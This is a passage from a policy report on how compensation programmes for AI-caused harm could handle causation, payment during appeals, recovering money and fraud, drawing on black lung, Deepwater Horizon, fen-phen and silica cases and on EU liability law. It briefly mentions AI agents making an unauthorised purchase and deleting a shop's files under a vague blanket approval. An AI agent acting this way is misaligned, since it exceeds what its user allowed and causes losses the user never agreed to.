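| 2020–2025 | 863 | 31% |

The presumption returned in 2010, but the approval rate did not rise until fiscal 2015. One possible reason is that the restored presumption attracted more claims, including weaker ones. Between fiscal 2010 and 2011, approvals rose from 509 to 755, but denials on the merits rose faster, from 2,096 to 3,298, so the approval rate fell slightly.

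The later increase is hard to attribute to one change. The rule requiring companies to show "no part" took effect early in fiscal 2014, but the rate that year was still under 19 per cent. The department also changed how it treated some company experts in 2014, and GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2026) cites research showing that the most severe form of the disease has become more common. The presumption may have contributed, but it is impossible to tell from these figures how much.

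The repeal is also hard to study. GAO's *Black Lung Program* (1990) reports that about 90 per cent of approvals through 1988 came from claims dating from March 1980 or earlier. Many of those claims fell under a separate interim presumption, which required only ten years of mining. GAO attributed the low approval rates that followed partly to lower dust levels and better health among miners.

### Experts whom one side pays

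A rebuttal often depends on how a doctor interprets an X-ray, and doctors' interpretations vary with who hires them. Researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago analysed 63,780 readings by 264 physicians in black lung claims filed from 2000 to 2013. Physicians hired by employers found no black lung in 84.8 per cent of readings, according to AuntMinnie's *Are physicians biased when reading black lung x-rays?*. The figure was 63.2 per cent for physicians hired by the Department of Labor and 51.3 per cent for those hired by miners. Compared with the government's physicians, both sides' experts favoured their clients, and the employers' experts did so by a wider margin. Some of the gap could reflect differences in the X-rays each group read.

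The best-known expert for employers was Paul Wheeler of Johns Hopkins. The Center for Public Integrity's *Johns Hopkins medical unit rarely finds black lung, helping coal industry defeat* (2013), an investigation with ABC News, found that the university charged up to ten times what miners typically paid for a reading. According to ISHN's *Sick miners denied black lung benefits due to Johns Hopkins' x-ray findings*, Wheeler had found no severe case in more than 1,500 X-rays, and biopsies or autopsies later revealed black lung in at least 100 cases after a negative reading. In 2014 the Department of Labor told its claims staff not to credit Wheeler's negative readings without persuasive evidence that they were reliable.

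The fees may not have changed the doctors' opinions. The university said the doctors did not receive the fees directly. Matt McCoy, a medical ethicist, told The Hospitalist that it is often impossible to tell whether payment changes doctors' behaviour or companies seek out doctors who already behave that way.

Selecting experts can distort a hearing even if all of them are honest. Suppose that 15 per cent of radiologists would independently conclude that the software made no difference in the woman's case. A hospital that consulted ten of them would have an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one who supported its position. If it submitted only that opinion, the official would not learn how many of the others disagreed.

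The Department of Labor's *Black Lung Benefits Act* (2016) addresses this problem by requiring parties to exchange the medical information they develop about a miner, including information they do not plan to use. An AI programme could adopt the same rule for replays and expert opinions. It could also appoint its own panel of radiologists and hide from them which side their answers would help.

### Paying during an appeal

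When a miner claims benefits, the Department of Labor identifies the company that may have to pay. That company has 30 days to accept or contest responsibility and 90 days to submit documents. After a tentative decision, each side has 60 days to submit evidence and another 30 to respond to the other's. Either side can then appeal to an administrative judge, then to a review board, and then to a federal appeals court.

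GAO examined nearly 53,000 miners' claims filed after 2012 and closed by August 2024. The median time to a first decision was about eight months, but claims that reached a judge took more than three years, and those that reached an appeals court took about seven. Of the miners who won approval, 2,620 died before their claims closed.

Forty per cent of approvals were appealed, usually by the company, but only 6 per cent of denials were. Companies often have more money and easier access to lawyers, and some miners give up, so the difference does not show that the department approves too many claims. The department initially approved 11 per cent of the claims, or about 5,800. This share is lower than the one in the table above because GAO also counted claims that ended without a decision on the merits. Appeals overturned 390 of the approvals, so roughly one in six appeals against an approval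 succeeded.

If the department has approved a miner's claim, an industry-financed trust fund generally pays the benefits until the dispute ends. But if the company wins, the miner may have to repay the money, which comes to more than $35,000 for someone with one dependent after an appeal of typical length. One widow told GAO that she was afraid to spend the payments. A miner who repaid two to three years of benefits later won a new claim but did not get the earlier money back.

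The department can waive repayment in cases of hardship, and it could probably afford to do so in every case except fraud. At $35,000 each, waiving repayment for the 390 reversals would have cost about $14 million, or $1.2 million a year, plus medical expenses. The programme paid more than $153 million in benefits in fiscal 2025. The low cost also supports the earlier suggestion that an AI fund should not reclaim payments made on honest claims.

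### How the EU directive presumes a defect and a cause

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on product liability also uses rebuttable presumptions, but it does not create a compensation programme. An injured person must sue a company in a national court. The directive lets countries use compensation schemes when no liable company exists or can pay, but does not require them to set one up.

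Under Article 10, the claimant starts with the burden of proving that a product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it. A court can then ease this burden in the following order:

1. It presumes that the product was defective if the company withholds evidence it must disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage.
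2. Once the claimant has established a defect, it presumes causation if the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect".
3. If technical or scientific complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, it presumes a defect, causation or both, provided the claimant shows that what she cannot fully prove is likely.
4. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose the woman sues the software company. She shows the court that her claim is plausible, and the judge orders the company to disclose its test results. If it refuses, the court presumes a defect. A missed tumour is typical of the damage that defective screening software causes, so the court also presumes causation. The company could rebut the presumption of causation with the log showing that the radiologist had recorded a negative reading before seeing the software's result.

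Statistics would help the company less here than they would help a hospital contesting a fund's award. The test under the directive is whether the defect caused the damage, so the natural comparison is with software that works properly. In the earlier example, that comparison raised the probability of causation from one third to 60 per cent.

Claimants may rarely be able to rely on breaches of the AI Act at first, because the EU has postponed most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The effect of the third step is also uncertain, because it depends on each country's standard of proof. Having to show only that causation is "likely" helps a claimant little where courts already decide cases on the balance of probabilities, but much more in Germany, where a judge must normally be convinced that the fact is true. The directive does not specify how strong a company's rebuttal must be, so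 this may also vary between countries.

Some of these ideas come from earlier cases. According to Mondaq's *Defective by design*, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2015 that pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. The argument is even stronger for software, because every copy of a version contains the same code. In 2017 the court allowed national judges to presume causation in a vaccine case even without scientific consensus, if the supporting facts were serious, specific and consistent.

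The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the directive does not cover money lost through an AI agent's actions. The reporter whose agent bought eggs without permission would have no claim under it.

A correction published in May 2026 moved the cutoff from 9 to 8 December 2026. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date, and the old directive continues to cover earlier ones. Countries have until 9 December to put the new rules into national law, and some may be late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that Austria had finished consulting on its law but the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Until a country passes its law, a claimant there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private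 company, although judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to cover fault-based claims. Kullas and Harta (2024), in *AI Liability*, an analysis for the think tank cep, explain that under Article 4 a court would have presumed only a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that this output caused the damage.

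The presumption also required the claimant to establish that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent that kind of damage, and that the breach could reasonably have influenced the output. For a high-risk system, the presumption did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant had enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other systems, it applied only if the link was excessively difficult to prove.

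In the mammogram case, the presumption might have connected poor training data with the wrong rating, but the woman would still have had to prove that the rating misled her radiologist. She might not have been able to use the presumption at all, because the proposal excluded systems that only gave a person information for a decision. Kullas and Harta note that people sometimes trust AI recommendations too much, which makes this distinction hard to defend. They suggest courts might look at whether the output played a determining role in practice.

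They support the presumption because AI systems are opaque. However, they criticise the phrase "excessively difficult" as vague and doubt that the treaty article cited in the proposal gave the EU the power to pass it.

The political debate resumed in October 2026, when Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants a new law that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook and that the EU needs less regulation. Henna Virkkunen, who heads the EU's technology policy, has also said the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

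The AI Act can lead to fines for a company, but it does not compensate the people the company has harmed. Opponents of a new law have a better argument in the new product liability rules, which will cover many injuries without proof of fault. Adding a second law before courts have applied the first could create more confusion than protection. But the product liability rules protect only natural persons, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use them to recover its losses from the July break-in. They may also not cover models that a developer is still testing. Supporters therefore have a stronger case for a law that fills these gaps than for another general presumption, and restoring Article 4 alone would not fill them.

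### When the hospital ignores a warning

Suppose the software company discovered, a month before the woman's scan, that its current version missed small tumours in dense breast tissue. It told every hospital to have a second radiologist read such scans until an update was ready. Her hospital acknowledged the message but did nothing. When she claims from an AI fund, the company produces the warning and argues that the hospital caused the harm.

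The evidence shows that the hospital was also a cause, but it does not show that the software was harmless. The first radiologist would probably have found the tumour if the software had worked, and another radiologist might have found it anyway if the hospital had arranged a second reading. Both failures can pass the but-for test, so the fund should pay her. A programme that lets firms rebut a presumption by proving "another cause" should define this as a cause that would have produced the harm even without the AI system's failure. Otherwise, a firm could defeat a valid claim by showing that someone else was careless too.

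The result would be different if the hospital had switched the software off before her scan in response to the warning, because AI would not have been involved. A programme might reduce the award of a patient who ignored a clear warning, but this woman never saw the message.

In a lawsuit under the EU directive, the warning could matter earlier, when the court decides whether the software was defective. Courts consider a product's instructions in that decision, so the company could argue that software with a clear warning was safe enough. If the court still found a defect that caused the harm, the hospital's fault would not reduce what the company owed her under Article 13. The company would have to seek a contribution from the hospital under national law.

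The fund can similarly pay the woman first and then decide who should repay it. Suppose the fault caused tumours to be missed in 100 patients, and second readings would have found 80 of them. The company alone is responsible for the other 20. If it shares responsibility equally with the hospital for the 80, the company owes 60 per cent of the total and the hospital owes 40 per cent, or $30,000 and $20,000 of a $50,000 award.

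Charging the hospital for all 80 would give it a stronger reason to follow warnings, but would also encourage the company to issue them constantly instead of fixing its software. A warning should reduce the company's share only if it specified the fault and what the hospital should do about it.

### Recovering the money

A fund could try to recover its payments in court. The EU directive lets a person or body sue in the victim's place if national law or a contract has transferred her rights to them. But a fund that pays when the probability of causation is only 40 per cent will be unable to recover many of its awards this way, because the company could rebut causation. The fund could instead charge the company 40 per cent of each award through its annual levy. For 100 awards of $50,000, the company would pay $2 million and the rest of the industry $3 million.

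The black lung programme uses a simpler rule, usually charging the last company that employed the miner for at least a year, without measuring how much dust each employer was responsible for. In August 2026 an appeals court held a company liable for benefits to a miner who had left in the mid-1980s, according to HRD's *Coal company must pay black lung benefits decades after miner left*. An equivalent rule for AI might first charge the firm that controlled the system's settings, and let that firm seek a contribution from others.

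If a mistake prevents the government from making any company pay, the miner still gets black lung benefits. Robert Rule worked in West Virginia mines for 38 years, the last ten months for Wildcat Energy. Insurance Business' *Fourth Circuit shifts black lung claim to trust fund* reports that a court decided neither company in the case had to pay. The trust fund, which was already $5.1 billion in debt, had to cover his benefits instead.

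## Detecting and limiting manipulation

When a common fund pays an award, as the black lung trust fund did for Robert Rule, no single firm loses much if the award is unjustified, so few people have a strong reason to check it. Claimants, their lawyers and doctors, the firms that report incidents and the authority's own staff can all gain from a distorted finding about cause. A rise in claims is weak evidence of manipulation, because claims can also surge after a change in the rules, as shoulder injury claims did. But enough unfounded claims can make a presumption table not worth having, as they nearly did in the hypothetical fund with 10,000 claims.

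The best-documented abuses come from outside statutory no-fault programmes. The Deepwater Horizon and fen-phen cases were court-approved settlements, and the silica cases were ordinary lawsuits. Lawyers who work for a share of the payout have more to gain from filing many claims in such cases than in most public programmes, so these cases probably show the problem at its worst.

### A revenue formula in place of proof

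In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history. In 2012 BP agreed to compensate businesses around the Gulf of Mexico that had lost money. Few of them could have proved that the spill caused their losses, so the settlement relied on location and revenue instead. The Deepwater Horizon Court Supervised Settlement Program's *Brief in Response to Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* reproduces the rules.

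Most businesses in the zone nearest the coast did not have to prove causation at all. Those in the next two zones could qualify with a V-shaped revenue pattern. Let *R*₀ be a business's revenue over three consecutive months before the spill, *R*₁ its revenue in the same months of 2010, and *R*₂ its revenue in those months of 2011. The business passed if:

*R*₁ ≤ 0.915 × *R*₀ and *R*₂ ≥ 1.05 × *R*₁

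In the middle zones, revenue had to fall by at least 8.5 per cent and then rise by at least 5 per cent. In the outermost zone, the thresholds were 15 and 10 per cent. A shop whose summer revenue fell from $100,000 to $90,000 and then rose to $95,000 would pass in the middle zones, whatever had caused the drop. Businesses with a smaller drop, or no recovery, could qualify with additional evidence, such as a decline in the share of revenue from distant customers.

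Claimants could also choose any three consecutive months from May to December 2010, which gives six periods, and compare them with 2009, the average of 2008 and 2009, or the average of 2007 to 2009. That makes 18 chances to pass. If an unaffected business had a 10 per cent chance of passing each comparison by luck, and the comparisons were independent, 85 per cent of such businesses would pass at least one. Because the periods overlap, the true figure would be lower, but still above 10 per cent. After passing, a business could choose different months to calculate its loss.

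None of this required anyone to lie. In September 2012 the claims administrator, Patrick Juneau, asked about an accounting firm whose income had fallen because one of its three partners was on medical leave. BP replied that the firm would qualify for its full calculated loss, and that false positives were "an inevitable concomitant of an objective quantitative, data-based test".

### BP's objection and the rulings

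By late 2013 BP was arguing that the administrator had to check whether the spill had caused each loss before applying the formula. *BP appeals to Supreme Court over 'scattered' compensation claims* (Snyder, 2014) reports BP's claim that $76 million of the $2 billion paid had gone to businesses whose losses had nothing to do with the spill, including lawyers who had lost their licences and warehouses that had burned down before the spill. BP disputed another $546 million paid to claimants far from the coast, whose lines of business, it said, had no logical connection to the spill.

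The courts rejected the argument. In *In re Oil Spill* (2013), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana held that BP could not contradict the position it had taken to get the settlement approved, when its lawyer had called the presumption for the nearest zone "irrebuttable". On appeal, the Fifth Circuit agreed in *In re Deepwater Horizon* (2014) that claimants did not need evidence of causation and only had to declare, under penalty of perjury, that the spill had caused their loss. Judge Southwick wrote that even highly paid consultants can misjudge why a business had a bad year, and that investigating causation in every claim could be overwhelming. The full court refused to rehear the case, with eight judges voting against rehearing. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2014, according to Fortune's *U.S. Supreme Court rejects BP challenge to Gulf spill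 settlement* (2014).

BP had more success on accounting. Suppose a builder spent $60,000 on a job in July 2010, and the customer paid $100,000 the following January. Cash records would show a $60,000 loss for July, although the job made a $40,000 profit. In December 2013 the district court ordered the administrator to match revenue with the expenses that produced it. In 2017 the Fifth Circuit upheld the general method for doing so but rejected four special methods that reallocated revenue between months, according to Justia's *In re: Deepwater Horizon* (2017). 600 Camp's *BP settlement gets real, more or less* (2017) lists these as the methods for construction, education, agriculture and professional services. They were inconsistent with the text of the settlement, which illustrates how hard it is to repair a formula once both sides have signed it.

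BP originally expected to pay about $7.8 billion, though its payments were not capped (Claims Journal, 2013). The same district court's *In re Oil Spill* (2021), which closed the programme, reports awards of more than $12 billion on over 178,000 claims. About 20,000 other claimants settled separately for roughly $5.1 billion.

BP may have underestimated the damage, so the overrun does not measure false awards. BP's own 2014 figures are more informative. If all $622 million of the payments it disputed were false, false awards made up 31 per cent of the total, or 45 cents for each dollar correctly paid. Paying everyone would then have been better than paying no one if a false denial was at least half as bad as a false award. BP had reason to exaggerate the false awards, but its count also seems to leave out businesses like the accounting firm, whose losses might have been only partly due to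 the spill.

Acceptable results on average do not justify paying the owner of a warehouse that burned down before the spill. The settlement could have kept its formula and listed a few documented events, such as a fire or a lost licence, that would defeat a claim. An AI fund that uses a formula should do this, and should set the comparison period itself. For example, if a publisher claims that an AI search tool took its readers, the fund should compare the same months for every publisher.

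### The detection rate that deters fraud

A rule that fits its purpose can still attract people who lie about their facts. Suppose a false claim gains $50,000 if nobody detects it. If officials do detect it, the claimant gets no award and loses a further $150,000 in penalties and costs. With a detection probability of *d*, the expected gain is:

(1 − *d*) × $50,000 − *d* × $150,000

This is negative when *d* is more than 50,000/200,000, or 25 per cent. A risk-neutral claimant, who cares only about the average result, would then have no reason to cheat. A claimant who fears a large loss would stop at a lower rate, and one who thinks officials never check would cheat whatever the rate.

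The detection rate is lower than the audit rate because audits miss some fraud. The table assumes that an audit catches 80 per cent of the false claims it examines, and varies the penalty that the fund can collect.

| Collectable penalty | Detection rate needed | Share of claims to audit |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 25% | 31% |
| $50,000 | 50% | 63% |
| $10,000 | 83% | Impossible, even if officials audit every claim |

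Large penalties do little to deter people who could never pay them. They can also frighten honest claimants with incomplete records, so a fund should reserve large penalties for deliberate lies.

Checking many claims briefly may cost less than auditing fewer in depth. In the fund with 10,000 claims, auditing 31 per cent at $20,000 each would cost about $62 million. Suppose a $1,000 check, such as a call to the hospital to confirm the date of a scan, catches only 30 per cent of the false claims checked. Officials would have to check 83 per cent of all claims to detect the same share of false ones, but this would cost just over $8 million.

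No audit rate will deter people who sincerely but wrongly blame an AI system. Only an accurate table protects against paying them.

### Mass-produced heart scans

Few claimants could produce convincing false medical evidence alone, but a doctor or lawyer can do it hundreds of times, as happened with the diet-drug combination fen-phen. Fenfluramine, one of the two drugs, and Redux, a close chemical relative, came off the market in 1997 after reports of heart-valve damage. A $3.75 billion settlement trust later paid users with serious injuries.

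A claimant needed a doctor to certify from a heart ultrasound that one valve leaked at least moderately. The settlement defined "moderate" as a jet of leaking blood that covered at least 20 per cent of the heart's left upper chamber on the image. The Third Circuit, the appeals court for the case, noted that about 90 per cent of people have a mild or trace leak. A technician or doctor who drew the jet too large could therefore make a normal heart appear to qualify for a claim worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

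The volume of claims was the first sign of trouble. The trust expected 5,000 claims for serious heart injuries but received 17,000 between February and August 2002, according to California Healthline's *Court Finds Fen-Phen Claims ‘Medically Unreasonable’*. Associated Press' *Drug trust targeted with bogus claims* reports that the total later reached 71,000, and that the trust had paid about 2,700 of them an average of $400,000 each. Paying all 71,000 at that rate would have cost about $28 billion.

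In November 2002 the trial judge, Harvey Bartle, ruled on 78 disputed claims. His ruling, *In re Diet Drugs*, records that the trust had asked not to pay them, with support from both the drug's manufacturer and the lawyers for claimants as a group. Bartle found that the 78 claimants had not shown heart-valve damage, despite diagnoses from two doctors working for their law firms. One doctor had received $725,000 for interpreting 725 scans, and the other was due a $1,500 bonus linked to each diagnosis, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Mass Tort Medicine Men* (2003). Banning bonuses would have affected only the second doctor, although a flat fee of $1,000 a scan also rewards a doctor whose findings bring repeat business from a law firm.

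The trust's own audits could approve a diagnosis based on a misleading image. An auditing cardiologist asked whether the diagnosis had a reasonable medical basis, and the image could provide one even if a technician had made it misleading. The court later ordered a second review to look for deliberate misrepresentation. A Third Circuit decision describes a claim that the first auditor accepted and the trust denied after the second review. The trust also hired an expert to examine how technicians had used the scanners, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. An AI fund could make the same mistake if it authenticated a log without asking how it was produced.

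### Ten thousand silica diagnoses

Silicosis is a lung disease caused by breathing silica dust. By 2003, one Texas judge, Janis Graham Jack, had the silica claims of more than 10,000 people before her. In *In re Silica Products Liability Litigation* (Jack, 2005), she considered whether the doctors' methods were reliable enough for their diagnoses to count as evidence. All but one of the diagnoses were "fatally unreliable", according to *RAND Institute for Civil Justice Report on the Abuse of Medical Diagnostic Practices* (Behrens and Schaecher, 2010), an article written from the defence side. Jack concluded that lawyers, doctors and screening companies had "manufactured" the diagnoses "for money".

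Two patterns in the data were hard to explain innocently. About 6,800 of the 10,000 claimants had also filed asbestos claims, although WUSF (2006) reported that Jack thought a person was about as likely to have both diseases as a golfer is to make a hole in one. A single screening company took the X-rays behind 6,757 claims (Southeast Texas Record, *Nursing background led judge to question silicosis screenings*, 2024). Questioning confirmed the suspicion when one doctor withdrew hundreds of diagnoses, saying they were never meant as actual diagnoses.

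The ruling does not prove that all of these people were healthy, because a worker with silicosis could have gone through an unreliable screening. But RAND's *Diagnostic Abuse in Silica Litigation* (2009) credits it with helping to end the wave of lawsuits. The patterns were visible because one court had all the claims. If the claims had been spread across 111 courtrooms, each judge might have seen only a few plausible X-rays.

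This is the best evidence for checking patterns across claims, which AI funds could do cheaply. If a law firm sends old mammograms to a radiologist who finds an overlooked tumour in 90 per cent of them, while other radiologists find one in 30 per cent of similar scans, the fund should have its own panel read a sample of the firm's scans. It should also compare claims with lawsuits, in case a patient tells the fund that the software misled her radiologist but tells a court that the radiologist ignored the software's warning.

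Auditing doctors takes far fewer checks than auditing claimants. If 30 per cent of a doctor's 725 readings are wrong, a random sample of 20 has a 99.9 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Even if only 10 per cent are wrong, the chance is 88 per cent. One wrong reading could be an honest mistake, but it is a reason to check more of the doctor's readings. A doctor who might lose the right to submit evidence also has more at stake than a claimant with a single claim.

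### Veterans' claims consultants

A large industry has developed around applications for veterans' disability benefits, a statutory programme. Veterans can ask their own doctor to complete a disability benefits questionnaire, a standard form describing their condition, but some companies charge for preparing claims and arranging the examinations. An investigation by the news organisation The War Horse found that some charge five times the increase in a veteran's benefit. If that means the monthly increase, a company would earn $5,000 from a rise of $1,000 a month and nothing from an accurate form that left the benefit unchanged.

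The companies may take more from veterans than from the government. Marine Corps Times' *Unaccredited claims coaches profit off veterans with little oversight* (2023) reports that one firm drew two dozen complaints to the Federal Trade Commission and well over 100 to the Better Business Bureau. In 2019 the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) warned the firm that it might be illegally representing veterans without authorisation and charging them for it, but the firm was still in business four years later.

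Fee rules seem to have had little effect without penalties. The VA has sent close to 40 cease-and-desist letters in a decade, according to Task & Purpose's *VA responds to worries about new focus on ‘telltale signs’ of fraud*. The number rose sharply in 2024, but the department released no letters from 2025 and would not say whether it had sent any, Air Force Times reported. Congress and state legislatures are considering rival bills that would either crack down on the companies or let them charge legally.

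According to VA Loan Network's *WaPo VA Disability Fraud Investigation*, a 2025 Washington Post investigation described fraud cases and gaps in oversight but not widespread fraud by veterans. In October 2025, the VA Office of Inspector General told a Senate hearing that questionnaires from outside doctors can increase the risk of fraud. In February 2026, the VA said it was developing software to scan these questionnaires for signs of fraud.

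The plan alarmed many veterans. MyBaseGuide's *VA’s Review of Over 1 Million Disability Claims Sparks Concern* reports that some feared the VA would reopen old claims, since an official had said the software could analyse more than a million forms. *VA’s DBQ Fraud Tool* (Ioannilli, 2026), a guide from a law firm that represents veterans, describes concerns about due process and about legitimate claims being reviewed. The VA has promised not to reduce or deny any claim solely because of the software.

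That promise matters even if the software is quite accurate. Suppose 5 per cent of a million forms are fraudulent, and the software flags 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the honest ones. It would flag 40,000 fraudulent forms and 47,500 honest ones. More than half the veterans flagged would have done nothing wrong, so a flag is a good reason to call the doctor but not to stop a payment.

The Senate's *Fraud in VA Disability Exams Act of 2025*, as described by Congress.wiki, would require the VA to notify veterans whose forms look suspicious. It would also bar the department from changing benefits because of an inspector general's investigation unless the veteran is convicted of fraud. This would protect veterans whom a dishonest consultant misled, but leave some false awards in place. For an AI fund, a new examination by a neutral doctor would be a better response to a suspicious form.

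Neutral examiners make mistakes too. In The Capitol Forum's *As Veteran Disability Exam Contracts Approach Rebidding* (2026), a veterans' representative complains that VA contractors ruled out a form of arthritis because of a negative X-ray, which is not the test for it. An examiner with no incentive to please a claimant can still be incompetent, so a fund should audit its own examiners as well.

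### Forged and staged evidence

People forged records before AI made it easy. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Inspector General's Fraud Watch* (2026) describes a defendant accused of submitting counterfeit service papers, fake treatment records and photographs of his late father's medals in nine failed attempts to get disability benefits. In another case, a medical device company paid $550,959 to settle allegations that its sales team had invented medical records. Neither account mentions AI, and there is little evidence on how often people use it to forge compensation claims.

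AI makes it easier to write a detailed false medical report. Officials should get the record directly from the clinic and confirm that the doctor saw the patient, a check that works equally well on reports forged without AI. Looking for machine-like prose would be a poor defence, since honest doctors also use AI to draft letters.

Anyone can fake a screenshot of a chatbot conversation. Officials could use the digital fingerprint suggested earlier to detect an altered transcript, but not a staged one. For example, a claimant could ask a chatbot the same question 60 times until it gave dangerous advice, save the genuine transcript of that reply, and claim to have followed it. The full session log would include the other 59 attempts, so officials should ask for the surrounding activity, limited to a few days to protect the claimant's privacy. They would also need separate evidence that the person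 acted on the advice, such as a pharmacy receipt.

Users can stage harms by AI agents as well. A user who regrets a purchase could delete the instruction to buy and report the payment as unauthorised. The company's copy of the log would still show the instruction and so protect the fund, which is another reason not to rely on records from one side.

### Firms that report late or blame the user

Reporting firms usually gain by making AI's role look smaller. They can file late, leave out incidents, or describe an AI failure as a user's mistake.

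In August 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an audit of Tesla's crash reports. Tesla had submitted many of them several months or more after the crashes, although most were due within one or five days of the company learning of a crash (NHTSA, 2025). Some arrived in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA then formally demanded more information, including through its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) in October.

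Tesla's delay in reporting crashes mattered whatever the reason, because reports that arrive months later are too late for an early-warning system. Late filing does not establish that Tesla hid anything, since a software fault could explain a batch of old reports. In a 2026 letter about Tesla's data, Senator Markey's office complained of "a distorted picture" of the safety of the company's driver assistance.

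Officials can find late reports by comparing two dates, but they need a second source to find missing ones. Suppose police and insurers identify 200 crashes in which a company's automation was on, and the company has reported 150 of them. If it reports other crashes at the same rate, it reports 75 per cent of all its crashes, and a total of 600 reports implies about 800 crashes. The estimate will probably be too low, because severe crashes are more likely to appear in both sources, but it gives a regulator a reason to demand the company's logs.

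Blaming the user is harder to detect because the incident may appear in the records under the wrong heading. Suppose an AI agent deletes a shop's files after the owner clicks "approve all". The company can call this user error, even though the agent never explained that the approval covered deletion. The draft European guidance gives companies a reason to blame the user because it excludes harm caused by unexpected user errors.

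One sign of manipulation would be a jump in incidents classified as "user error" after a rule made malfunctions more expensive. A regulator can also give a random sample of incidents to reviewers who do not know the company's classification. If the company attributes 70 per cent of the sample to user error and the reviewers attribute 40 per cent, the company should have to explain the difference. Companies should report what the system displayed, what the user did and what happened next, and leave the classification to the regulator. Companies' labels for layoffs have already proved unreliable for the same reason.

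Direct access to logs would limit manipulation further, because officials could choose which incidents to examine. The argument for it is strong, but there is little evidence yet of how well it works for AI. A company could still decide not to record something, so the usefulness of access depends on the rules about what companies must log.

To deter concealment, penalties must reflect both what a company saves by staying silent and its chance of being caught. If concealing a fault saves $10 million, the chance of detection is 20 per cent, and a company that is caught loses the savings, the penalty must exceed $40 million. New York's new law limits the fine for a first violation to $1 million. Under the same assumptions, that would deter concealment only if it saved less than $250,000. Lawsuits and bad publicity would add to the losses from being caught, but a large developer could still easily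 accept the fine.

### The authority's own staff

In 2013 the judge overseeing the Deepwater Horizon settlement appointed Louis Freeh, a former FBI director, to investigate the claims office. Freeh (2013) reported in *Independent External Investigation of the Deepwater Horizon Court Supervised Settlement Program* that a staff lawyer had received part of the fees from a claim he had referred to an outside firm before joining the office. The lawyer also had an undisclosed business with one of the firm's partners, and had told Patrick Juneau, the claims administrator, that he had no conflicts of interest. Freeh found conflicts among other senior staff but no improper conduct by Juneau.

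National Fisherman's *Judge asked to rescind Gulf spill award* reports that Freeh later concluded the claimant had received more than $357,000 with the help of tax returns he had never filed. A direct request to the tax authority would probably have exposed them. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana ordered stronger anti-fraud controls, a review of suspicious claims and efforts to recover money. In March 2015 BP dropped its attempt to remove Juneau and said it was satisfied with the improvements (Associated Press, 2015). BP was paying the claims and had strongly criticised the programme, so its satisfaction is fairly good evidence that the controls had improved, though nobody measured how much fraud they prevented.

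An authority can also distort results without anyone taking money. Managers under pressure to cut spending can look for false awards and ignore false denials, and managers under pressure to pay quickly can do the reverse. BP's first compensation fund, which closed in 2012, paid $6.2 billion to more than 220,000 claimants. An outside audit led to $64 million in additional payments to underpaid claimants, according to the Department of Justice. The auditor also found overpayments. The fund did not try to recover them, which was humane, but the auditor did not try to count them all, so the overpayment rate remained unknown.

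The Capitol Forum reports that the VA's inspector general reviewed denied claims from veterans exposed to burn pits and estimated in July 2025 that the department had failed to take required corrective action on at least 25 per cent of them. An earlier report had raised the issue three years before. A programme that checks a million forms for fraud should put similar effort into checking its denials for mistakes.

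The blind re-decision described earlier could do both if the sample included refusals as well as awards. An outside auditor should draw the sample, because managers who choose their own files can avoid the embarrassing ones. The programme should also assign claims to officials at random and require staff to disclose financial ties to claimants, law firms and AI companies. Random assignment would have made it harder for the Deepwater Horizon lawyer to help a particular firm, and would let auditors compare officials who handle similar claims.

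## Comparing the designs on four AI cases

Good auditing reduces errors and fraud in any programme, but the design has more influence on who gets paid and how soon. The five designs below combine the methods described so far in different ways. In all of them, an industry levy funds awards of up to $50,000, and on the day a claim arrives, officials order firms to preserve their logs. If a design requires officials to estimate the probability of causation, they pay the claim when that probability exceeds one third.

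- **Table only:** Officials pay claims that meet an entry in the illustrative AI table and refuse all others.
- **Table plus inquiry:** Officials apply the same table, then investigate off-table claims that involve a large loss or narrowly miss an entry.
- **Expert score:** Three outside experts apply the AI score sheet to every claim, and each then estimates the probability of causation. The fund uses the middle estimate.
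- **Certification:** The authority investigates a software version or an event and pays everyone in the groups it certifies. It does not consider isolated claims.
- **Pay first:** The fund pays anyone who can show a loss and the involvement of an AI system. It investigates the cause afterwards and tries to recover the money from the firms responsible.

Nobody has run these designs side by side, so the ratings below are judgements based on the older programmes.

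| | Table only | Table plus inquiry | Expert score | Certification | Pay first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast: officials check a few facts | Mixed: off-table claims take months | Slow: experts read every file | Mixed: slow for the first claimant, fast for later ones | Fastest: an invoice or log is enough |
| False awards | Medium: some coincidences meet an entry | Medium: inquiries add a few more | Low: experts consider other causes | Low on average, but one mistake affects a whole group | High: other causes do not matter |
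| False denials | High: new harms have no entry | Medium: people without records still lose | Medium: missing evidence earns no points | High: isolated victims get nothing | Low: only people who cannot show AI use lose |
| Exposure to manipulation | Medium: claimants can adjust dates and symptoms | Medium: both sides can also choose friendly experts | Medium: whoever supplies the file influences the score | Medium: firms can lobby a single decision-maker | High: a claimant needs only a loss and proof of use |
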